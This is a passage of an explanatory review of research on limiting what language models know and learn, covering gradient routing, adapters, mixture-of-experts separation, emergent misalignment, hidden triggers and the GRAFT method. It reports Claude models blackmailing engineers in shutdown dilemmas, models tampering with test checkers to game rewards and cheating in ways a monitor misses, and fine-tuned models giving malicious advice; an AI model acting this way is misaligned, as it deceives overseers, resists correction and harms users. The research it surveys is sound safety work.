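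Shilov and colleagues measured the effect more directly in models that trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They compared the gradients that Spanish and English stories produced when nothing was blocked. Spanish stories mostly changed the part reserved for Spanish, even without labels. They also calculated how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. In one run, the model read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. With the reserved part off, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was

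$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

By the same definition, a filter's leakage is always 100%, because the whole network learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The models are tiny, though, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology. Still, the gradients are good evidence that absorption happens. Roland and colleagues did not test directly whether absorption explains their own result.

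Their half-labelled experiment has two other weaknesses. They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those with unusual vocabulary. If none of the labelled documents resemble the missed ones, the module may not have learned anything useful for processing them. The researchers also shrank each module to an eighth of its usual size to get good results, and reported scores only with all the modules off, so the experiment does not show whether such small modules would still meet a virology laboratory's needs.

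A related method relies on a similar effect without blocking any gradients. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 units were always on, and each article switched on its own 100 units, chosen at random from a pool of 8,000. The model tended to store facts unique to an article in that article's own units, because the shared units received conflicting updates from every other article. Switching off an article's own units removed most of those facts, while facts that also appeared elsewhere remained. In a test with the Harry Potter books, the removal also withstood retraining that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

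This is close to ideal for removing one copyrighted book or one person's private information. It is less suitable for removing a dangerous subject, because facts that appear in several papers would remain in the model. GRAM suits that purpose better because it limits how much the shared parameters can learn about the whole subject.

### Low-rank adapters

GRAM's closest rival is an older and simpler technique. The developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a separate low-rank adapter for each sensitive domain. An adapter leaves a large table of parameters W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

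$$W' = W + BA$$

In the 800-million-parameter model, W had 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10.2 million. B had 128 columns and A had 128 rows, so the adapter had only 128 × (1,600 + 6,400) entries, or about 1 million. Roland and colleagues chose this size so that each adapter had about as many parameters as a GRAM module.

With complete labels and one domain on at a time, adapters did nearly as well as GRAM in this model. With the virology module fully on, GRAM's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98 and the adapter's about 0.95. The researchers point out that their experiment favoured adapters, because each domain had little data and the models went through it only once. An adapter may be too small to hold everything in a much larger body of text. When the researchers built GRAM modules in the form of adapters, or trained ordinary modules the way they had trained adapters, the results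 depended almost entirely on the training procedure rather than the shape of the modules.

Adapters did much worse when all four were on at once. Performance fell in every domain, while GRAM's virology score held steady. The researchers do not have a clear explanation for the difference. Adapters also did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing (0.85), because the frozen model had been trained on the unlabelled virology papers.

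Adapters may well be the better choice for a company whose customers each need one sensitive subject, because they require no change to pretraining and the company can add one for a new subject later. GRAM is more attractive if customers want several subjects together, or if the labels are poor. A company could also train an extra adapter for each popular combination. This would lose part of the saving but would still be much cheaper than training another model from scratch.

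### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three, the compute ratio of the missing domains fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning English, which it can learn from any text, whereas a large model already has good English, so more of its later improvement comes from learning virology.

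Roland and colleagues note that, although the ratio fell, the larger models were still better at the missing domain in absolute terms. The ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and the baselines improved faster. If a system becomes dangerous at some fixed level of skill, a large model could therefore pass that level with its module off, even though the module makes more difference than it would in a small model.

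The larger models also seemed harder to retrain, and Anthropic presents this as a sign that getting around the protection takes relatively more effort as models grow. But the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every model size, which was about a fifth of the domain's training data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the attacker having less data relative to the domain's training data.

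The evidence is also weaker for the largest models, because the researchers ran each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's virology score with the module on jumped at 5 billion, probably because they had changed how they combined gradients from different batches without adjusting another setting to match. They expect a corrected run to score close to filtering and adapters.

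### Overlapping subjects and later training

Modules face the same problem as filters where dangerous and ordinary knowledge overlap. Roland and colleagues measured error word by word and found that switching off a module mostly raised it on specialist terms, such as "latency" in a sentence about a virus or "scission" in one about nuclear fission, and hardly affected the rest of the sentence. This is reassuring for vocabulary and facts, but less so for skills. Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned ordinary programming. A much more capable model with the same division might still find a flaw in a program just by understanding the code. Cloud and colleagues hoped that gradient routing could isolate a smaller set of capabilities than a filter, which has to remove a whole document or leave it in, but they acknowledged that removing one capability may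 unavoidably harm others.

None of the models was large enough to show whether removing a module would stop someone from doing harm. Shilov and colleagues judged their model too small for tests of hazardous knowledge to mean much. Like the GRAM team, they measured only how well their model predicted text. Text prediction is usually a good guide to task performance, but a developer would want to see the restricted model fail at practical virology work.

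The models had also only been pretrained. A company would next train such a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which could strengthen or weaken the separation. If the core has to answer questions about viruses during this stage, it might start to learn knowledge meant for the module. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing to the later training of existing models with up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

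A commenter on an online post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether removing knowledge would still help once models can keep learning after release or work out the missing facts themselves. The reply, much the same as for filtered models, was that learning the subject first takes extra computation and that a company that still controls the model can monitor what it reads.

GRAM had not been used in any of Anthropic's production models when the company described the research in July 2026, and Anthropic wrote that "we're not sure it ever will be". A company using the method has to decide which subjects to separate before its most expensive training run. If it later discovers that another subject is dangerous, knowledge of that subject will already be spread through the core.

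## How far mixture-of-experts models divide into domains

Many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts. They contain thousands of small sub-networks, called experts, and in each layer that has them, a learned router selects a few for each token. In an ordinary model, an expert usually does a scattered collection of small jobs, and knowledge of a subject such as biology or law is spread over many experts. A developer therefore usually can't make a narrow model by deleting the experts on other subjects. GRAM's modules match subjects because the developer assigns them by label instead of using a learned router.

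### The router and the balancing penalty

Companies use this design because it saves computation. Take a layer that has eight experts and uses two for each token, like the layers of Mixtral, a well-known open-weight model. The router gives each expert a probability, say 0.05, 0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Top-k selection keeps the k highest, which here means experts 2 and 6. Many models then rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, so the output is

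$$y = 0.6\,E_2(x) + 0.4\,E_6(x)$$

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token. The other six experts do nothing for this token. The next word in the sentence may go to a different pair, and the next layer has its own router and experts. Nobody tells the router what a subject is. Training adjusts it along with the rest of the network to reduce the prediction error.

Left to itself, a router tends to favour a few experts, which then get most of the training and become even better choices. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because engineers often put experts on different chips. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty to the training error:

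$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the router's choices that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gave that expert. If the layer uses all eight experts equally, the penalty is 8 × 8 × (1/8 × 1/8) = 1. If a document of computer code uses only experts 1 and 2, half the time each, the penalty is 8 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 4. Training can lower the penalty by sending some of the code to the other six experts.

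How strongly this happens depends on how much text the penalty covers. Qiu, Huang and colleagues point out in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that most open-source training software calculated the penalty separately for each small batch, which holds only a handful of documents, often from one domain. A batch of pure code would then have a high penalty unless its tokens were spread across all eight experts. If the penalty instead covers four documents together, the code could use experts 1 and 2, a court opinion 3 and 4, a biology paper 5 and 6, and a news story 7 and 8. Each expert would get an eighth of the tokens, so the penalty would be 1, even though each document uses only two experts.

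Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods in models with up to 43 billion parameters. With small-batch balancing, the router used much the same experts for code, mathematics and literature. With large-batch balancing, it clearly favoured certain experts for each subject, and the models scored about two points higher on benchmarks. Balancing over small batches of tokens drawn at random from the large batch worked almost as well, so the difference came from the variety of the text, not the amount. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) notes that newer models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 balance their experts more loosely, which gives the experts more room to specialise by subject.

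### What individual experts do

Even in recent models, few experts seem to have a single subject. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined one late layer in each of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each expert, they found the 20 text features that best predicted whether the router would choose that expert, and sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. A specialist in one subject should have all 20 features in one group, while 20 features assigned at random would cover about 16.6 groups. The average expert covered 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

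This arrangement may be efficient. Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics can share an expert because they seldom come up together, whereas related topics would interfere with each other if they shared one.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found more specialisation, but more by task than by subject. They collected the 20 passages in which an expert's output contributed most to the model's internal state, and had a language model describe the expert's job in one sentence. To test the description, another language model used it to pick out other passages where the expert was active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another completes chemical names. An expert in Qwen3 responds to the provinces and counties of Iran. A few experts come close to having a subject,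 such as one that works mostly on legal and patent documents.

Lasy and colleagues measured what leads the router to select an expert, while Herbst and colleagues measured what the expert does when it contributes most. An expert could have one clear job then and many smaller jobs the rest of the time.

Herbst and colleagues also grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But part of that gap would probably appear whatever the experts specialised in, because coarse clusters average out differences that fine ones reveal.

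Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined individual units within experts. In six models, they identified the 6.25% of units in each layer that contributed most to a subject such as medicine, mathematics or code. The sets overlapped by 58% to 74% when they came from different text samples on the same subject, and by 15% to 24% when they came from different subjects. Random sets would overlap by about 6%. These models therefore have units tied to particular subjects, but the experts containing those units also serve other subjects.

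The units are concentrated in certain experts. Zhou and colleagues looked for experts with an unusually large share of the units that mattered to only one subject. Depending on the model, these made up 13% to 23% of all experts and held 66% to 83% of such units. A developer who deleted them to remove a model's medical capability would leave 17% to 34% of those units behind, and would also damage whatever else the deleted experts did.

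### Assigning subjects by hand

A developer can avoid this mixing by deciding in advance which expert gets which text. In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues sorted their training data by source and gave each of the eight sources, which included medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments, its own expert in every layer. During training, all the tokens in a document went to the expert for its source. The developer could later add an expert for a new subject or remove one for an unwanted subject.

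DEMix improved predictions most in small models. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 17.8 at the smallest size, compared with 20.6 for an ordinary model, and 13.4 at the largest, compared with 13.8. The separation between domains was also incomplete, because the parts of the network outside the experts were trained on text from all eight sources. Removing the medical expert leaves whatever those shared parts learned from medical papers.

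Branch-Train-MiX, a method from 2024, trains copies of one model separately on different subjects and then merges them into a mixture of experts. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) explains that the merged model needs further training on all the datasets together. This joint training makes the method a poor way to keep subjects apart, because text on one subject can change the experts trained on others.

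FlexOlmo avoids the joint training. An organisation with private data freezes a public model and trains one new expert alongside it. It also trains the numbers that the router will use to recognise text suited to the new expert. These numbers start as an average of numerical summaries of the organisation's documents. The developer can then combine several experts by putting them side by side and stacking their router numbers, without anyone sharing data. In a test with seven datasets, the combined model did 41% better than the public model on average across 31 tasks.

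Because no other part of the network was trained on an organisation's data, deleting that organisation's expert completely removes the data's influence. This guarantee is stronger than DEMix's or Branch-Train-MiX's, but it covers only the dataset, not the whole subject. The public model was trained on ordinary web pages, which presumably include plenty of mathematics, so it would still be able to do some mathematics after the developer deleted the mathematics expert. To keep virology in one expert, a developer would also have to filter it out of the public data.

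### Letting documents form the groups

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, object that labels for a whole training set are hard to get and often ambiguous, and that a fixed list of subjects limits what the model can do. Their method needs to know only where each document begins and ends. Since the tokens in a document usually share a subject, EMO makes them share a pool of experts too. The router calculates its probabilities for every token in the document, averages them, and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

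$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the list of probabilities for token t. With eight experts and d = 4, a virology paper might get a pool of experts 1, 2, 5 and 6, and each of its tokens would use two of those four. A similar paper would probably get a similar pool, so over many documents, experts that often share a pool come to process text on related subjects.

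The rule conflicts with small-batch balancing, which spreads the tokens of one document across different experts, so Wang and colleagues balanced over large batches. They also varied the pool size d at random from document to document. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts performed worse when given many more or fewer than 32.

The main model has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token, so only about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active at a time. After training on 1 trillion tokens, it scored 42.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 42.4% for a standard mixture of experts. It was slightly worse on some other tests, including school mathematics. The researchers then chose a subject, kept the experts that the router used most for sample questions, and deleted the rest.

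| Experts kept | Drop in EMO's score | Drop in the standard model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

A 15-point drop would leave the standard model close to guessing on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The standard model apparently used large-batch balancing too, so EMO's advantage seems to come from the shared pools. Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens by the experts the router chose for them. The standard model's groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's groups were based on subjects, such as health or US politics.

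Adding the shared-pool rule after standard training helped less. Wang and colleagues trained a finished standard model with the rule on another 50 billion tokens. With 16 experts, it scored 35.4% on MMLU, compared with 39.9% for EMO.

These results are compatible with what Herbst and colleagues found in standard models. They asked whether people can describe a single expert's job, while Wang and colleagues asked whether a group of experts can work without the others. An expert that closes brackets has a clear job, but a mathematics model also needs many experts with other jobs, and a small group from a standard model may not include them all.

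### What is left after removing experts

EMO's experiments measured the skills the researchers wanted to keep, so even if a quarter of the experts can do mathematics, they may also hold knowledge of virology. The parts of the model outside the experts were trained on every subject, as was the one expert in each layer that is always on. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off biomedical experts where misuse is a risk, but they leave this to future work.

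Researchers could test the idea by deleting the experts that a dangerous subject uses most and measuring how well the remaining network performs on that subject. They would compare this with deleting the same number of experts at random, check the model's other abilities, and then try to restore the missing subject by retraining. The retraining matters because these models can score low even when the knowledge remains. *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning often just changes the router, so that questions no longer reach the experts that store the knowledge. Safeguards can be localised too. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that refusal can depend on a few experts, which may make it fragile.

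Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, come closest to running this test. They tried to move hazardous knowledge into new experts, rather than use groups that had formed by themselves, as in EMO. They took three already trained open-weight models and added eight experts to each layer, copied from the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. They also weakened the originals. In further training, hazardous text could change only the new experts and general text only the old ones, though both could change the router. They then deleted the new experts.

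The table shows accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | Deleted, then cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% |

Deleting only the new experts left Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 with about two-thirds of their margin above guessing, and Gemma 4 with more than four-fifths. Deleting the same number of old experts at random from Intern-S2 made almost no difference, so the new experts did hold knowledge of the subject, but much of it was also in the rest of the network. The researchers needed RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, to bring the scores close to guessing. Putting the new experts back into Qwen3.5 after RMU raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so an authorised user could still have nearly the full capability.

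The cleaned-up models lost some general ability. Qwen3.5, for example, fell from 82.4% to 77.2% on MMLU. Most of the loss in each model was in biology and health subjects.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out life-science material. If a developer did this with the new experts attached and then deleted them, the released models would score between 41.3% and 55.0% on the hazardous questions. Protection from RMU alone was much less durable, and those models scored 71.5% to 81.0% after the same fine-tuning.

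Someone who downloads the public version would not have the new experts to absorb what the model relearns. When the researchers fine-tuned the cleaned-up models without those experts, the scores rose to between 55.7% and 64.6%. The fine-tuning data contained no biology, and an attacker would presumably include some.

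## Whether narrow training makes a model's aims safer

Filters and modules limit what a model knows, but fine-tuning experiments suggest that training a model for one job doesn't similarly limit the aims it learns. A few thousand examples from a single domain can change how a general model behaves in other domains.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on Python code with security flaws made it often give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

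*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave every copy the same 44 test questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

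Training on wrong answers in any one domain made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers in the same domain did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Mixing in correct answers could prevent the effect, but the amount needed varied by domain. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, whereas for code it took 75%.

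The effect does not require a very large model. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent.

### Why a broad change is easier to learn

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's internal state h while it writes:

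$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here d is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength. For some features, a positive α made the original GPT-4o misaligned and a negative α made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm.

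In their explanation, a model that learns to predict novels, forums and satire during pretraining has to learn how characters of many kinds talk, including nasty ones. When the model is then fine-tuned on bad advice about cars, making a nasty character more active reduces the error, because that character would give bad advice about cars. But it would also give bad advice about money and health. To give bad advice only about cars, the model would have to learn to treat cars differently from other topics, and the training data gives it no reason to, since every example is about cars.

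In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

There is also some direct evidence that the narrow solution is harder to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models reach broad misalignment more efficiently, and hold it more stably, than misalignment in one domain. Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by changing how the size of the training steps rose and fell while a model learned to give risky financial advice. They looked for runs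 that learned the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. The differences they found shrank as they added test questions. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still work.

The persona explanation is not settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested, and notes that the kind of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things. A single villainous persona would not explain this difference, but a mixture of several personas might.

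### Good training that stays narrow

Good examples have sometimes had a much narrower effect. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that a company is about to shut it down, and the model has the chance to blackmail an engineer. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the original dilemmas only from 22% to 15%.

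Training worked better when the responses explained the ethical reasons for the choice. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But these models did worse on a separate automated audit of their behaviour than a model trained on different material, in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The advice data produced the same improvement on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much text.

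Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never chose blackmail. Yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is less informative than the experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes this problem as common at Anthropic, where efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

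These results suggest that bad examples from one domain make a model worse everywhere, while good examples from one kind of situation improve it only there. This would be a problem for anyone building specialist models, because a mistake in the training data could affect the model's behavior in every domain, while the correction might not.

### Whether the asymmetry holds

In some experiments, narrow training on good examples improves a model's behavior more broadly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%, even though the misalignment had come from training on code.

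Such a quick recovery may be partly an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Restoring a model's earlier character is also presumably easier than teaching it a better one.

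*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the effects of good training can spread beyond the tests used in training. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents worked on several benchmarks at once for each failure, so this training was broader than a set of near-copies of one test.

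Training a model to misbehave on a narrow task doesn't always make it broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, and it gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions, although it did become more deceptive in other tests. Researchers also disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents broader misalignment, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test questions.

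People also judge the two kinds of training by different standards. A handful of malicious answers to unrelated questions is enough to show that bad training has spread, but nobody would call a model safe unless its good training worked in nearly every situation. Good training would therefore seem to spread less far even if both spread equally.

How much training examples reveal about the character behind them may matter more than whether the examples are good or bad. Somebody who gives subtly dangerous health advice is probably careless or malicious in other ways, whereas an AI that declines to blackmail one engineer could have almost any character. Kutasov and colleagues found that explanations made a large difference. Claude rewrote each response in the final step of preparing the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step,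 the misbehaviour rate after training was 19% instead of about 1%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the original discovery, narrow training on good behaviour may also produce an "emergent alignment".

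### Bad behaviour behind a trigger

A model can also learn a bad habit that appears only in certain contexts, so ordinary tests miss it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding good data can cause this. In one experiment, they told the general model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried faint statistical traces of the model that wrote them. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists still answered questions in English. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that an ordinary Qwen had written for other users, the new copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

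The same thing happened with three other kinds of data. The bird experiment used outdated names from an 1838 book. The third experiment used responses that cheat on a task, with an instruction to cheat. Developers sometimes add such an instruction, called an inoculation prompt, so that the model connects the bad behaviour with the instruction and behaves well when the instruction is absent.

| Bad data | Behaviour measured | Bad data alone | With good data added |
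|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers Michael in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names, given to Michael | Answers Michael like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating, with an inoculation prompt | Gives misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled "7" | Reads other digits with the patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

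Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the bad data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so a model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to connect German with the task, because the task is a much larger part of the example, and then nothing happens in a conversation without number lists. The good examples contain the task without any trace of German, which leaves only the name. The share of the trait that appears in conversation is

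$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where n_p is the number of bad examples, n_c is the number of good ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the good examples resemble the bad ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 bad examples alone give

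$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03$$

Adding 100,000 good examples shrinks the 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 0.76. The formula does not explain why a different model, Gemma, learned to answer in German from 50,000 bad examples without any good ones.

This matters for specialised models because companies sometimes train one model on the outputs of several of them. Clarke and colleagues warn that if one specialist has a hidden flaw, its domain could act as the trigger and the other specialists' outputs as the good data. The combined model would then misbehave only in that domain, and a test that left the domain out would miss the problem. They did not test this case, but their results show that training on a dataset separately cannot always establish that it is harmless.

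### Models that were never general

Nearly all of these experiments began with a general model. Even the small models, which had as few as half a billion parameters in Turner and colleagues' work, had learned from ordinary text before fine-tuning, so their training data already included many villains.

The digit classifier is an exception. It is a small network trained only to read digits, and it has no character in any ordinary sense. Yet it learned a broader rule than its examples required, responding to the patch even on digits that had never carried it in training. Narrow models can therefore generalise in unintended ways without a persona, though the only damage this one could do was to misread digits.

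If the persona explanation is right, a model trained only on protein sequences should not become malicious after fine-tuning on bad data, because it has never learned to imitate a malicious person. It might still predict shapes badly or make systematic errors that testers miss. It would also lack most of the knowledge needed to act against people's wishes. This is a fairly good argument for models that are narrow from the start, but it rests on the persona explanation, not on experiments with protein models.

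The argument that narrow training makes a model's aims safer doesn't apply to specialists built from general models, as most specialist language models are. These keep the characters they learned in pretraining, and even respectable training data may bring out the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent as well as misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless human-written data. One possible reason is that new training can overwrite earlier safety training. A company that turns a general model into a chemistry assistant should therefore test its behaviour on subjects other than chemistry.

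A programming model trained from scratch would probably have fewer personas to draw on than a chatbot, but it could still learn to cheat. Developers often improve such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. If the score comes from automated tests, a model can earn it by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. This behavior, called reward hacking, requires only a flawed score and enough skill to exploit it. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to prevent it.

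### Confining cheating to removable parameters

Developers can use a program or model, called a monitor, to look for cheating, and lower the score whenever it finds some. But monitors miss some cheating, and training with this penalty still rewards whatever they miss. Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, instead uses the monitor to decide which part of the network learns from each attempt, as gradient routing does with labelled text.

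They freeze an existing model and add two sets of new units to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. Both sets are active while the model works on the task. If the monitor finds nothing wrong with an attempt, both learn from it. If it detects cheating, only the set for deletion learns. The updates to the two sets are

$$g_{\text{keep}} = g_{\text{unflagged}} + g_{\text{anchor}} \qquad g_{\text{delete}} = g_{\text{unflagged}} + 2\,g_{\text{flagged}}$$

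The factor of 2 makes up for the set that doesn't learn from flagged attempts. Without this factor, the model would learn more slowly from detected cheating than from undetected cheating, and the monitor would again act as a penalty. The anchor term comes from separate training on tasks where cheating is impossible, with only the permanent units switched on, so that the model learns to work without the others.

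In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B played a number game. Given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, it had to find a sum that used each number once, such as 44 + 19 + 35. The model returned its solution along with a copy of the program that checks it, and earned full marks if that copy accepted the solution. It could cheat by making the checker accept anything, by removing the rule that it must use each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

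Without a safeguard, the model made the checker accept anything in most attempts. With a penalty, it never did so, but it removed the rule about numbers in about 26% of attempts, and a developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that it no longer cheated. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but only in the way the monitor could detect. After the researchers deleted the extra units, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its success rate in a version of the game that did not allow cheating was also about 16 percentage points higher than before.

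The cheating also spread to other tasks, though not very far. With the extra units in place, the model cheated on 39.6% of attempts in a different set of programming problems, compared with 11.5% for the original model. It often wrote the expected answer directly into its program, which was impossible in the number game. Deleting the units reduced the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five tests whose instructions looked less like the game's, the rate hardly rose even with the units in place.

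Ward and colleagues also tested GRAFT in six toy settings with a much smaller model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor recognised all of these words except "indeed", so a penalty based on the monitor taught the model to use "indeed". Across the six settings, the model cheated less with GRAFT than with any other method they tested.

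Their largest experiment did not use reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of other AI systems working on programming tasks. Half of the recordings included cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating was labelled. They then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never did, whereas a model trained only on the honest recordings cheated on about 30%. Never cheating could be a drawback for a user with a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as testing a checker. Without the instruction, models trained with most of the methods cheated at similarly low rates. The researchers trained only one model with each method, so small differences mean little.

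GRAFT has some practical drawbacks. The permanent units sometimes learned the real task less well than they did with a penalty, perhaps because part of the useful skill went into the units the researchers deleted. If the model cheats on every attempt, it never produces an honest solution to learn from. In a version of the number game where only half the problems allowed cheating, an inoculation prompt worked as well as GRAFT and was simpler, though Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that such a prompt can become a trigger.

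It is also unclear how often GRAFT would be needed, or how well it would work with realistic monitors. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties fail, and in the reinforcement learning experiments their monitors followed simple rules with simple gaps. Companies might use a language model as the monitor, and its mistakes would be harder to describe. GRAFT can also fail if the cheating the monitor catches has little in common with the cheating it misses.

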